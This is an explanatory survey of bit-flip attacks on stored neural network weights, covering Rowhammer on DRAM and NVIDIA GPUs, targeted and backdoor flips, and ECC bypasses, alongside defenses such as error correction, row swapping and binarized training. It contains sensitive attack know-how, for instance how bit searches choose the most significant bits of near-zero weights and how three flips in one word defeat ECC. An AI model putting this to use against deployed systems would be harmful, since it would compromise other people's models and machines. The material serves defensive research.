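# Hardening, Detection and Restoration: Three Defenses Against Tampering with Neural Network Weights

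## What does flipping a few bits do to a network, and where can a defender step in?

A neural network is a program whose behavior comes mostly from numbers, called weights, that are learned from data. Engineers design the layers and the order in which they run, and training sets the weights. The trained weights are stored in a computer's memory as bits. In a bit-flip attack, an attacker changes chosen bits in the stored weights to alter the network's behavior. The attack happens after training, while the network is in use, so vetting the training data does not prevent it.

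Most of the research concerns convolutional networks, image classifiers that slide small learned filters across a picture. A defender can step in at three points. Hardening prepares the network before an attack so that flips do less harm or are harder to aim. Detection identifies changes in the weights or the network's behavior during operation. Restoration repairs the network afterwards. All three depend on how computers store weights and how attackers choose which bits to flip.

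### Weights as small integers

Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant called its bias, applies a simple function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier used throughout this literature, has about 11.7 million weights. Training normally uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, which record a sign, an exponent and a fraction, much as scientific notation does. For deployment, engineers often convert the weights to 8-bit integers, which is called quantization. This reduces their memory use to a quarter and lets the hardware use integer arithmetic, which takes less compute.

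The conversion needs one extra number per layer, the scale. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, computed it by dividing the layer's largest weight by 127. Each weight then became the nearest whole number of steps of that size:

- scale = largest weight in the layer ÷ 127
- stored integer = original weight ÷ scale, rounded
- weight the network uses = stored integer × scale

The rounding reduces accuracy only slightly. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, ResNet-18 classified 69.76% of the images correctly before quantization and 69.50% after.

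Computers write signed integers in two's complement. The eight bits, from b7 down to b0, have fixed values, and the highest one counts as negative:

integer = −128·b7 + 64·b6 + 32·b5 + 16·b4 + 8·b3 + 4·b2 + 2·b1 + b0

The format therefore covers −128 to 127. The highest bit, b7, is the most significant bit (MSB). A weight stored as 5 has the bits 00000101. Flipping the MSB gives 10000101, which is −128 + 4 + 1 = −123. With a scale of 0.01, the weight changes from 0.05 to −1.23. Flipping the lowest bit instead would change the stored value from 5 to 4 and the weight from 0.05 to 0.04, which hardly matters.

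An MSB flip always moves a weight by 128 steps. Since the scale is the layer's largest weight divided by 127, the jump is slightly bigger than that largest weight. The effect depends on the weight's starting value. A stored 120 becomes −8, so a strong connection nearly disappears. If the stored value is 5, it becomes −123, which turns a negligible connection into one of the strongest in its layer, with the opposite sign. This second case is more useful to an attacker, and Kummer, Moustafa and colleagues (2025) note in *Crossfire* that bit-flip attacks tend to pick the MSBs of weights near zero.

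Floating-point weights are far more fragile than quantized ones, because flipping an exponent bit multiplies the weight instead of adding or subtracting a fixed amount. If the top exponent bit of a 32-bit 0.05 flips, the weight becomes about 1.7 × 10^37. In simulations by Rakin and colleagues, a single flip of this kind in a randomly picked weight made the floating-point ResNet-18 malfunction. Quantization limits how much one flip can change a weight, so later researchers mostly treated the 8-bit network as the harder and more interesting target.

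However, the ceiling does not apply to a quantized network's high-precision tensors. These are a few small parameter arrays, such as biases and normalization weights, kept at 16 or 32 bits. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, found that the protection credited to quantization holds only when flips are spread evenly over all the parameter bits. In six convolutional networks, the 8-bit arrays held between 90.3% and 99.8% of those bits, so a random flip nearly always hit one of them.

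### How bits come to flip

Rowhammer is a fault in memory chips. DRAM, the main memory of nearly all computers, stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell and arranges the cells in rows. The charge leaks away, so the chip refreshes it, typically every 64 milliseconds. Repeatedly accessing one row makes the cells in neighboring rows leak faster, and some of their bits can flip before the next refresh even though no program has written to them. Researchers described the effect in 2014, but existing device models still do not explain all the major observations from real chips, according to Mutlu's *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026). Vulnerable cells are rare, about 0.05% according to a figure cited in *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and manufacturing variation gives every chip its own pattern of them. Graphics processors have the problem too. *GPUHammer* (2025)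 showed it in their memory, and The Hacker News reported it in cards with error correction (*New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000*, 2026).

Lasers, electromagnetic pulses and disturbances of the clock or power supply can also corrupt data, but they generally require physical access to the machine. Rowhammer needs only software running on the same hardware, which makes it a concern on shared cloud servers. *A Survey of Bit-Flip Attacks on Deep Neural Network* (*Electronics*, 2023) puts Rowhammer's share of recent articles on bit-flip attacks at 45.5%, the largest of any method.

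A flipped weight also lasts, because a machine that only runs a trained network reads the weights repeatedly and does not normally rewrite them. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2024) point out in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* that undetected corrupted bits can therefore affect every later request, whereas a network still being trained often recovers because training keeps updating the weights.

### Chosen flips and random flips

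Before 2019 many engineers regarded neural networks as tolerant of small errors in their weights, and for random errors they were largely right. When Rakin and colleagues flipped 100 random bits in the 8-bit ResNet-18, its accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 0.6 percentage points. Then they chose the bits. It took 13 flips, out of 93 million bits, to bring the network from 69.8% to 0.1%, which is what guessing among 1,000 classes would achieve. (The 69.8% is the accuracy before quantization; the 8-bit version started at 69.5%.)

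Their algorithm, progressive bit search, looks for the flips that raise the network's loss the most. The loss is a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and training consists of pushing it down. Stated formally, the attacker maximizes

loss(network with flipped bits) − loss(original network)

while the number of changed bits stays under a limit. Trying every combination is hopeless, since 93 million bits already form more than four thousand trillion pairs. The search therefore uses gradients, the same quantities that guide training, which estimate how much the loss would change if a given number changed slightly.

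In each round, the algorithm ranks the bits within every layer by the size of their gradients, provisionally flips the top one, measures the loss and restores the bit. It then keeps the one flip across all layers that raised the loss most, and the next round starts from the damaged network. Measuring the loss matters because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but an MSB flip changes a weight by 128 steps, so the ranking alone can mislead. The procedure used a sample of 256 ImageNet images and did not need their correct labels, because it used the intact network's predictions as targets.

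Rakin and colleagues ran the attack five times on each of four ImageNet classifiers and counted the flips needed to push accuracy below 0.2%.

| Network | Bits of weight storage | Accuracy at 8 bits, before the attack | Flips needed (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 489 million | 56.13% | 17 |
| ResNet-18 | 94 million | 69.50% | 13 |
| ResNet-34 | 174 million | 73.13% | 11 |
| ResNet-50 | 204 million | 75.84% | 11 |

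Larger networks were no more resistant; among the three ResNets, the larger ones needed slightly fewer flips to collapse. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, most runs needed fewer than 20 flips, but the number varied widely. An 8-bit ResNet-32 collapsed after 8 flips in one run and after 31 in another. Storing the weights in 6 or 4 bits instead of 8 made no consistent difference. The flips were simulated by changing the stored numbers directly, so the counts measure how fragile the networks are, not how hard it is to flip those particular bits in a real chip.

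The attack's success depends on which weights the search chooses, as well as on hitting their high bits. One bit in eight of an 8-bit weight is an MSB, so 100 random flips hit twelve or thirteen MSBs on average, about as many as the total number of flips in the attack on ResNet-18. The random flips changed individual weights by comparable amounts but had little effect on the network's accuracy. The position of the weights also matters. In VGG-16, another image classifier, 20 flips confined to the first layer reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10.06%, which is chance, while 20 flips confined to the last layer left it at 84.61%. Rakin and colleagues suggest that an early error grows as it passes through later layers. They add that this explanation may be too simple for ResNets, which have shortcut connections and a more even spread of flips across the layers.

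The gap between 13 chosen flips and 100 random ones shaped the defenses that followed. Because of it, the ordinary test of fault tolerance, injecting random errors and measuring accuracy, tells us almost nothing about safety from an attacker. Since the attacker has to search for the right bits, much of hardening tries to disrupt that search or to shrink the jump a chosen flip can cause. The search also tends to pick certain kinds of bits, above all MSBs, which a detector can watch closely. And a dozen damaged weights among millions should be easier to repair than general corruption. All of this assumes that the attacker keeps searching in the usual way. An adaptive attacker, one who knows the defense and chooses flips to get around it, may accept less effective bits that the defender is not watching, and testing a defense only against progressive bit search does not cover that case.

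### Three things an attacker may be after

The 2019 attack is untargeted, meaning that it is designed to make the network's answers worthless for everyone. People who look at the output will notice quickly, because the classifier suddenly puts most pictures in the wrong class.

A targeted attack makes the network misclassify inputs the attacker chooses and leaves its other outputs mostly unchanged. In *T-BFA*, Rakin, He and colleagues (2020) used a search similar to the earlier one but changed its objective so that the network would label images from one class as another. With 27 flips among 88 million bits, ResNet-18 labeled every ImageNet picture of a hen as a goose. Overall accuracy was 59.35%, about ten points below the intact network's usual score. They also defined a stealthier variant, which adds a penalty to the objective for errors on all the other classes. Such an attack could,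 in their example, make a car read a stop sign as a high speed limit but every other sign correctly.

The third goal is a hidden backdoor. The network behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a small patch of pixels, and then gives the attacker's chosen answer. The attacker must control some inputs as well as some weights. Early designs for a small CIFAR-10 network called for 84 flips, later ones called for 12, and by 2025 a method for floating-point networks used one. Roy and colleagues tested backdoors on three commercial memory chips, counting the unintended flips along with the intended ones. Close to 90% of the triggered images were assigned to the attacker's class, and accuracy on normal images stayed above 83%. An intact ResNet-20, one of the two networks they used, scores about 92% on the same benchmark, so the backdoor was fairly well hidden but not completely.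 *BridgeHammer* (2026) plants a backdoor through memory that a processor shares with its built-in graphics unit.

A defender who watches overall accuracy will catch a collapse but may miss attacks with the other two goals. If accuracy returns to its old level after a repair, the collapse is over, but a backdoor could still be there, because the backdoored network also scored well on ordinary inputs. So a defense that has been shown to handle collapse, the attack that Kummer and colleagues and many others assume, may not work against the other two.

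### The usual threat model

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what the attacker knows and can do. Most papers on bit-flip defenses use much the same one, and their results hold only under those assumptions.

In *T-BFA*, Rakin and colleagues describe the standard "white-box" attacker, who has the weights, the gradients and some of the test data, but not the training data or training settings. This level of access is plausible because many deployed networks are copies of public models, and researchers have extracted the structure and parameters of private ones by observing the hardware they run on. Some papers assume more access. Kummer and colleagues, for example, also give the attacker some of the training data. It makes sense to overestimate the attacker, because a defense that survives a stronger attacker should survive a real one. The *Electronics* survey makes this argument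 for what it calls the full-knowledge model, in which the attacker also knows which defense is in place. A white-box attacker does not necessarily know this, so a paper can use the term without testing an attacker who adapts to the defense. Newer attacks do not need the weights at all, as Abumandour and colleagues have shown.

An attacker can flip only a limited number of bits. According to Kummer and colleagues, the field regards more than 25 flips as difficult and 50 as an upper bound; their own experiments go up to 55. The limit exists because flipping particular bits in real memory is laborious, so it can change as techniques improve. Claims that a defense works depend heavily on this limit. For example, anyone who calls a hardened network safe because it survives 40 flips assumes that an attacker can't make 400.

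Within that limit, papers usually assume that the attacker can flip exactly the bits the search has picked. Roy and colleagues argue, however, that the bits an algorithm selects can never perfectly match the bits a given chip will flip, and that Rowhammer inevitably flips others nearby as well. The standard assumption therefore overstates the attacker's precision and leaves out these extra flips, which might help detection but would also have to be repaired.

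Finally, the defender has some secure storage, memory that the attacker cannot alter, for reference values, keys and spare copies of selected weights. Lee and colleagues explain that in many designs the defender can trust the memory on the processor chip, while the separate DRAM chips remain exposed. However, on-chip memory is too small to hold large networks. If it could hold all the weights, the problem would mostly go away. Much of the work in this field therefore goes into protecting a large exposed network with a small protected record.

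The secure storage may be less secure than assumed. Kummer and colleagues propose to build it with trusted execution environments, protected areas that processors such as Intel's (under the name SGX) set aside for sensitive code and data. But in 2019, Rakin and colleagues listed both SGX and error-correcting memory among the protections that Rowhammer research had already broken. Almost every guarantee from detection or exact repair depends on the attacker being unable to change the stored reference values. If the attacker can change them, a detector may raise false alarms or miss real changes, and a repair may write the wrong numbers back.

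### Before the flip, when it is noticed, and afterwards

The weight that changed from 0.05 to −1.23 illustrates what each family of defenses can do. Hardening takes place before an attack. A defender can limit the values that weights can take so that the jump is smaller, train the network so that an error in that weight matters less, or disguise the gradients so that the attacker's search picks a less damaging bit. The flip still happens, and hardening alone does not detect it.

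Detection happens after a weight has changed. A common method is to compute a signature, a short value derived from a group of weights, and compare it with a reference in secure storage. *BridgeHammer* includes a simple example. The defender computes a SHA-256 digest, a standard cryptographic fingerprint, of the clean weights in advance. The computer recalculates the digest from memory just before it runs the network, and refuses to run if the two differ. The check took 2.42 milliseconds for a network of 262 kibibytes and 206 milliseconds for one of 24.3 mebibytes. Because it runs only once, at deployment, it would not by itself reveal a later flip. It also doesn't repair the weights, so the network stays off, which may be acceptable where a pause is harmless but is not enough for a car in traffic.

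Restoration repairs the network after an attack. Exact restoration returns every weight to its original value, so the stored −123 becomes 5 again. Approximate restoration recovers most of the accuracy without recovering the original weights. A simple way to do this is to set the damaged weight to zero, which shrinks the error from 1.28 to 0.05, probably too little to noticeably affect the network's output. But a defender often knows only which group of weights contains the damage, and zeroing the whole group destroys healthy weights along with the bad one. Both kinds of restoration usually require some form of detection first, to locate the damage.

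Kummer and colleagues sort the defenses for convolutional networks roughly into three groups. They put training methods and gradient disguises under hardening, and hashing under detection. They call the third group "proactive", meaning defenses that anticipate how the attack works and favor restoring weights over removing them. The name refers to preparation and the aim is repair, so this group overlaps with hardening. One method from 2020 appears under both headings. It averages weights over small groups and clips the result, so that an altered weight has much less effect whenever the network runs. This can be seen as hardening, because flips do less harm, or as continuous approximate repair.

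The *Electronics* survey divides the field differently, into three groups. The first raises the number of flips an attacker needs, which is close to hardening. The other two detect flips, one by checking typical features such as hashes and the other with machine-learning models trained to recognize an attack. The survey has no group for restoration, perhaps partly because it dates from February 2023, but some repair methods already existed and were placed under other headings. For example, RADAR compares signatures of weight groups and zeroes any group that fails the check, but the survey lists it under detection and describes only the signatures.

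The two schemes also classify individual methods differently. Output code matching gives each class a longer code that overlaps with the codes of other classes, so that tampering with one class disturbs others. The *Survey of Bit-Flip Attacks* lists it as a way to raise the number of flips required, while Kummer and colleagues count it as detection. Both descriptions are fair, because an attack that disturbs other classes is harder to carry out and easier to spot. LIMA, a method that adjusts the lowest bits of the weights so that they encode a check on the highest ones, appears in both the survey's first and second groups. Crossfire, the system that Kummer and colleagues built for networks that process graphs, deliberately combines detection and restoration.

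For this reason it is safer to classify the parts of a defense than the defense as a whole. A signature detects a change and the zeroing that follows restores the network, but either step can fail on its own. The signature may miss a change, or it may catch one that zeroing cannot undo. The survey also leaves out countermeasures in the memory hardware, such as extra refreshes for rows under suspicious load, because they were not designed specifically for neural networks.

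## Why not rely on memory that corrects its own errors?

The simplest defense against bit-flip attacks would be memory that always returned the bits a program had stored, because then nobody would need to change the network. Servers and workstation graphics cards already offer a partial version of this with error-correcting code (ECC) memory, which stores extra check bits with the data and uses them to find and correct flipped bits. Engineers designed ECC for accidental faults, which are rare and scattered. It makes Rowhammer attacks much harder, but in August 2026 researchers took over a computer through a graphics card that had ECC switched on.

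### What error correction can and cannot fix

The usual scheme, SECDED ("single error correction, double error detection"), divides memory into small words and protects each one separately. According to *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (2026), ordinary ECC memory corrects one flipped bit per word and detects two.

A toy version with the same limits stores every bit four times, so that a 1 becomes 1111:

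- After one flip (1101), the ones are still in the majority, and the memory restores 1111.
- After two flips (1001), there is a tie. The memory reports an error but cannot repair it.
- After three flips (0001), the zeros are in the majority. The memory "corrects" the one good copy and returns 0, with no sign that the value is wrong.

Real codes need far fewer extra bits, because they compute each check bit from many data bits. When several bits in a word flip, the outcome depends on which ones. The circuit may correct one of them, do nothing or corrupt another bit that was correct, as *Revisiting RowHammer* (2020) explains.

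For accidental faults, it is sensible to correct only one bit per word. A gigabyte contains about 67 million words of 16 bytes, so if 16 flips land in it at random, the chance that any two share a word is about 1 in 560,000. But the number of such pairs grows with the square of the number of flips. With 377,000 random flips in the same gigabyte, more than 1,000 words would contain at least two. Researchers measured a rate of 16 flips per gigabyte on a graphics card in 2025, and 377,000 per gigabyte in 2026.

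Attacks, unlike accidents, can also be repeated deliberately. The cells that flip easily stay the same, so an attacker can look for the few words in which several bits flip and return to them. Such words exist in ordinary computer memory too. *Uncovering In-DRAM RowHammer Protection Mechanisms* (2021) reports tests of 45 modules of DDR4, then the standard computer memory, which found many 8-byte words with three to seven flips in modules from all three manufacturers. The search can expose the attacker, because it tends to cause errors that ECC detects and the operating system logs.

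### From GPUHammer to GPUThor

ECC could have stopped the first Rowhammer attack on a graphics processor. *GPUHammer*, a 2025 paper from the University of Toronto, reported eight bit flips in four banks (separate sections of memory) of an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 graphics memory. The attack used these flips against five ImageNet classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights. A single flip in an exponent cut each classifier's accuracy to below 1%, in one case from 80% to 0.1%.

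The team had told NVIDIA in January 2025. In July NVIDIA published a security notice that recommended turning on ECC, which corrects every flip the team had found. ECC slows networks on the A6000 by up to 10% and takes up 6.25% of the card's memory, so some owners leave it off. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

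*GPUBreach* corrupted such a card's page tables rather than weights. Page tables determine which parts of memory a program can reach, so corrupting them gave an ordinary program access to all the memory on the card. From there, the program took control of the host computer. The attack succeeded even with the host's IOMMU, which limits the parts of host memory a device can access, turned on. Two other teams also took over host computers in spring 2026, but their attacks worked only with the IOMMU disabled, according to Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*.

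Bit flips in page tables can do more harm than bit flips in weights, because they can let a program write anywhere in the card's memory. The usual threat model assumes an attacker can flip a few dozen bits, but a program with this access can replace as many weights as it likes. It can also disable the network without changing any weights. Lin, Yan and colleagues changed a single branch in the code of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, while it was in the card's memory. Accuracy fell from as much as 80% to zero, and a check of the weights would not have detected the attack.

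All of these attacks needed ECC to be off. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, removed that condition by making the hammering several times more intense. They first ran the attack without ECC on four cards, testing four banks on each, and counted how many flips fell into the same 16-byte word:

| Card | Flips per gigabyte, ECC off | Words with two flips | Words with three flips |
|---|---|---|---|
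| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 |

The double flips are about as common as expected by chance. If the flips had been distributed uniformly at random across the banks, about 265 words on the A5000 and 49 on the A6000 would have contained two. At these rates, some words get two or three flips without the researchers having to aim several at one word.

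Lin, Qu and colleagues then turned ECC on, but only on the A6000, because the other three cards belonged to a cloud provider that did not let customers enable it. For the A5000, the most vulnerable card, they could only estimate that ECC would report an uncorrectable error every 20 minutes. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* describes a takeover of all four cards with ECC on, which goes beyond what their paper demonstrates.

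On the A6000, hammering the four banks caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, or about one an hour. Each error stopped every program on the card until the card was reset. Since a cloud provider needs about 20 minutes to restore a machine, an attacker could keep the card out of service for about 5.5 hours a day. A network on that card would be unavailable during those hours, but it would not give wrong answers.

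Detection also came too late to prevent a takeover. After an uncorrectable error, the card kept running for up to 10 milliseconds, during which the attacking program could use the corrupted data. Of the 94 errors, 26 were in positions suitable for taking over the card. With these, the researchers could reach the host only if the IOMMU was off. They also found one word with three flips. ECC treated these as a single error and flipped a fourth bit. That silent error let them take over the host with both ECC and the IOMMU on. Finding usable errors took about four days, and the final stage took less than two minutes.

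However, flipping a chosen weight under ECC remains difficult. A 16-byte word holds sixteen 8-bit weights, and an attacker needs at least three flips in that word to change one of them silently. Four banks of the A6000 yielded one word with that many flips. The attack that ruined ResNet-18 with 13 flips would need a suitable word in exactly the right place for nearly every flip. ECC is therefore still a strong defense against the standard bit-flip attack. Attacking the page tables is more dangerous because one well-placed error can be enough.

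### Which cards are affected, and what NVIDIA advises

The four vulnerable cards all belong to NVIDIA's Ampere generation and use GDDR6 memory. The same hammering caused no flips on the mobile RTX 3080, the A10, the A30, the L4, the L40, the RTX 4090 or workstation cards from the later Ada generation. Some of these cards use other types of memory, GDDR6X and HBM2. NVIDIA also reported no flips on the GDDR6X and HBM2e devices tested, according to CyberInsider (2026).

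Lin, Qu and colleagues did not test any card with HBM3 or GDDR7, the memory in newer products such as the H100 and the RTX 5090. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* notes that these memory chips have additional built-in error correction, which turns on automatically. This correction probably hides single flips, but the researchers expect the memory to remain vulnerable to multiple flips, because attacks have already succeeded against DDR5 computer memory with similar protection.

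Finding no flips on a card is only weak evidence that it is safe. The researchers say the unaffected cards may have better protection against hammering or may require a more sophisticated attack. In 2025 the A6000 looked only slightly vulnerable, with 16 flips per gigabyte. A year later, a better attack on the A6000 produced about 7,000 times as many.

The A100 and later server cards can confine a detected error to the program that triggered it, so other users' work continues. But they rely on the same class of ECC, and three flips in one word could still go undetected.

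NVIDIA published new guidance on August 21, 2026, four days before the paper appeared. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computers for research, summarized it for its members. NVIDIA still recommends ECC on every card that supports it, but no longer as a complete solution. Owners should also:

- turn on the IOMMU and verify that it is working
- watch for corrected and uncorrected errors, unexpected resets and the retirement of damaged memory rows
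- review who shares a card with whom
- use data-center products where they need more assurance

A driver update alone does not fully solve the problem.

Watching the error counts is useful because an attacker will usually cause many corrected errors before finding a word with two or three flips. Lin, Qu and colleagues point out two limitations. The counter of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand and then mostly stops rising, so an administrator should respond to the first sharp increase. The card also retires a row only after it detects an uncorrectable error, so a silent error does not cause the row to be retired.

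### Preventing the flips

ECC acts after a bit has flipped. Memory makers and researchers have also tried to prevent flips, most directly by refreshing a row before it loses too much charge. Memory chips since DDR4 include a mechanism called target row refresh, which samples the rows that programs access most often and refreshes their neighbors. It can track only a few rows at a time, so attackers access decoy rows to make it miss the ones they are hammering. In the 2021 tests, ordinary hammering caused no flips in any of the 45 modules, but patterns tailored to the refresh mechanism caused flips in a very large fraction of rows. The A6000 has the same kind of protection, and both *GPUHammer* and *GPUThor* got past it. Refreshing all rows more often would prevent more flips, but it would take more time and power.

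Counting every row's activations is more reliable than sampling them. With per-row activation counting, part of the DDR5 standard, the chip keeps a counter for each row and raises an alert when one passes a limit, so that the neighboring rows can be refreshed in time. This requires new memory chips, and Lin, Qu and colleagues note that nobody has yet measured the overhead of such schemes on graphics processors. The limit must also be low enough to protect the weakest cells, and it has to fall as chips get denser. According to figures cited in *DNN-Defender* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023), flipping a bit takes about 4.5 times fewer accesses in newer low-power memory than in the older DDR3.

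Isolation works by keeping one user's data out of the rows next to another's. Operating systems and drivers can do this without new chips, but they need an accurate map of which rows are physically adjacent. On the GDDR6 cards, some flips appeared up to 15 row numbers away from the hammered row, because the numbering does not follow the physical layout. Page tables would need isolation too, because in *GPUBreach* the attacker corrupted the page tables of its own program, which separating users would not prevent.

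### Moving the rows that matter

*DNN-Defender* is one of the few hardware defenses designed for neural networks. Most memory protection treats all data alike, but this design focuses on the bits an attacker is most likely to choose. To find them, Zhou and colleagues run progressive bit search on their own copy of the network until its accuracy collapses. They record the flipped bits, undo the flips and repeat the search without those bits until the list is long enough. The memory controller then periodically swaps the rows containing the listed bits with other rows. Copying a row restores the charge in its cells, so even an attacker who knows the row's new location has to start hammering from the beginning.

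In simulations, a protected ResNet-20 kept its full accuracy of 91.71% on CIFAR-10 under an attack with 1,150 bit flips. Without protection, 20 flips reduced its accuracy to 10.90%. This result was to be expected, since the defense covered exactly the bits under attack. A second test is more informative because an adaptive attacker went on to flip unprotected bits. On VGG-11, another classifier, this attacker needed about six times as many additional flips when 8,000 bits were protected instead of 2,000. With 24,000 protected bits, the attacker's search worked no better than random flipping.

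The design exists only in simulation. Although advertised as having no hardware overhead, it needs two new processor instructions and changes to both the memory controller and the memory chip, which add about 0.02% to the chip's area. The controller must also move every listed row before an attacker can reach the number of accesses that causes a bit flip. If that number halves, the controller can protect only half as many rows. Because the list comes from a search for bits whose flips cause general collapse, it may leave out the bits that a targeted attack or a backdoor would use.

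### Why the network still needs its own defenses

ECC is well worth enabling on cards that support it. With ECC off, *GPUThor* caused about 57,000 flips in four banks of the A6000, and more than 99.8% of them were the only flip in their word, so ECC could have corrected them. With ECC on, an attacker who wants to change particular weights loses nearly all the available flips.

But the person who runs a network often cannot control the hardware. The Toronto researchers could not enable ECC on the cloud cards they rented, and other customers may not be able to either. A software update cannot add activation counters to cards already in use. Refreshing and counting also protect only against Rowhammer, not against a laser or a disturbance of the power supply.

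Defenses in the network itself can run on existing hardware and take into account which weights matter most. Some researchers build error-correcting codes into the weights. A signature check does not depend on how the weights changed, whether through a single bit flip or because a hostile program overwrote the whole layer. But none of this helps much once an attacker controls the entire machine, because the attacker can then alter the checking program as easily as the weights.

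## How can a network be trained to withstand flipped bits, and what does that guarantee?

An MSB flip is harmful because it moves a weight by 128 steps, slightly more than the largest weight in its layer. Most hardening methods shrink that jump through training, for example by storing each weight in a single bit. Others leave the jump unchanged but limit how far its effects spread. In some experiments, these methods have raised the number of flips an attack needs from a few dozen to more than a thousand. Researchers can also prove that no attack of a certain kind will succeed, but so far only for small networks and attackers who change a single weight.

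### One bit per weight

He, Rakin and colleagues (2020), in *Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack*, proposed binarization-aware training. Each weight keeps only its sign, and all the weights in a layer share one magnitude, the average size of the layer's weights:

weight the network uses = sign × average size of the layer's weights

The sign fits in one bit, so there is no high-order bit to attack. A flip reverses the sign and moves the weight by twice the layer's average magnitude.

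In the earlier example, where the scale was 0.01 and the layer's largest weight was 1.27, an MSB flip changed a weight of 0.05 by 1.28. If the weights in this layer have an average size of 0.15, binarization turns the 0.05 into 0.15. A flip then turns it into −0.15, a change of 0.30, which is less than a quarter of the earlier change. Layers with many small weights and a few large ones benefit most, because their average weight size is far below their maximum.

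However, the weight of 1.27 also becomes 0.15. Rounding a finished network this roughly would ruin it, so engineers have to train it with binary weights. During training, the computer keeps a full-precision copy of every weight. It uses only the signs of these copies to calculate the network's output, then applies corrections to the copies themselves. A sign usually changes only after many small corrections in the same direction.

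The sign function is flat everywhere except at zero, so its gradient is zero and can't guide training. Researchers therefore replace it with a smooth approximation during training. One version starts out almost as a straight line and gradually steepens into the sign function.

Binarization leaves some high-precision values in memory, such as the shared magnitude and the normalization weights, and an attacker can flip bits in those instead.

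### Pulling the weights toward two values

He and colleagues also proposed a milder method, piecewise clustering, which keeps the 8-bit format. It adds a penalty to the loss during training:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (spread of positive weights + spread of negative weights, added up over all layers)

The spread of the positive weights is the sum of their squared distances from their mean, and the spread of the negative weights is defined the same way, using their own mean. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the example in the published code (elliothe, *Bit-Flips Attack and Defense*) uses 0.001.

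In a layer whose positive weights are 0.05, 0.15 and 1.00, the mean is 0.40 and the spread is 0.35² + 0.25² + 0.60² ≈ 0.55. The penalty pulls hardest on the largest weight. The scale depends on that weight, so shrinking the weight makes every MSB flip in the layer smaller. The penalty also pushes the 0.05 weight upward, which helps because attackers prefer weights near zero.

If training could make all the positive weights exactly 0.40 and all the negative ones −0.40, the stored integers would be 127 and −127. An MSB flip would change 127 to −1, so the connection would almost vanish instead of becoming a strong one of the opposite sign. This change would be even smaller than the one a flip causes in a binary network. In practice, a network needs weights of different sizes to be accurate, so the ordinary loss keeps them from converging to these two values and the protection is weaker.

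### How many more flips does the attacker need?

He and colleagues tested the defenses on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 10% accuracy. With the defense, the attacker needed 19.3 times as many bit flips to push ResNet-20 below 11% accuracy, and 480.1 times as many for VGG-11. If the undefended ResNet-20 takes 28 flips, the figure given in later work, the defended one takes about 540.

Later figures for the same defense are much lower. Rakin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RA-BNN*, a paper that shares four of its authors with the 2020 one, compared several versions of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10:

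| Version of ResNet-20 | Accuracy before the attack | Flips needed to reach about 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights | 91.71% | 20 |
| 8-bit weights with piecewise clustering | 90.02% | 42 |
| 8-bit weights, 16 times the capacity | 93.7% | 49 |
| Binary weights | 89.01% | 89 |
| Binary weights and binary signals between layers | 82.33% | 1,080 |
| RA-BNN | 90.18% | 1,150 |

Here binary weights raise the number of flips from 20 to 89, a factor of about 4.5. They reduce accuracy by 2.7 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for clustering. The paper does not explain why 89 is so far below 540.

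The benefit also varies between networks. Binary weights raised the number of flips needed from 17 to 157 on ResNet-18, with almost no loss of accuracy, but only from 34 to 48 on a small VGG network. The 2021 preprint of *RA-BNN*, by the same team, put the overall improvement from binary weights at 4 to 28 times. Chance probably accounts for some of the variation, since flip counts differ widely between runs on the same network, and Rakin, Yang and colleagues ran their attack three times and reported the best run. Binary weights seem to help, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain, and the factor of 480 is a poor guide to what another network would gain.

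### Binary signals and wider layers

RA-BNN, short for "robust and accurate binary neural network", also binarizes the activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Only the original image and the input to the final layer keep more detail. This explains the large increase in the table from 89 flips to 1,080, probably because a damaged weight changes the sum in a neuron, but the next layer receives only the sign of that sum. If the sign stays the same, the damage has no further effect.

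However, this ResNet-20 is right only 82.33% of the time, compared with about 92% for the 8-bit version. Rakin, Yang and colleagues recover most of the loss by widening the network, which means adding channels to its convolutional layers. Each channel has its own set of filters, so extra channels let the network represent more even if each weight is crude. Tripling the width of every layer brings accuracy close to the 8-bit level but makes the network nine times as large, because the number of weights grows with the square of the width.

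RA-BNN therefore learns how much wider each layer should be. Every possible channel has an on-off switch, and training adjusts the switches along with the weights. Gradients cannot pass through an on-off switch, so the method represents each one by a continuous number, adds random noise and pushes the result toward 0 or 1. In the preprint's example, the layers stop growing after about 35 rounds of training. The engineers then freeze the new structure and train the weights again without the switches. The final ResNet-20 uses about seven times as much memory as the plain binary one, which is slightly less than the 8-bit version uses.

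The team also attacked larger networks, with a limit of 5,000 flips:

| Network and benchmark | 8-bit accuracy | RA-BNN accuracy | RA-BNN after 5,000 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 93.47% | 91.75% | 80.39% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 93.74% | 92.92% | 39.90% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 75.19% | 72.29% | 54.22% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.10% | 60.90% | 37.10% |

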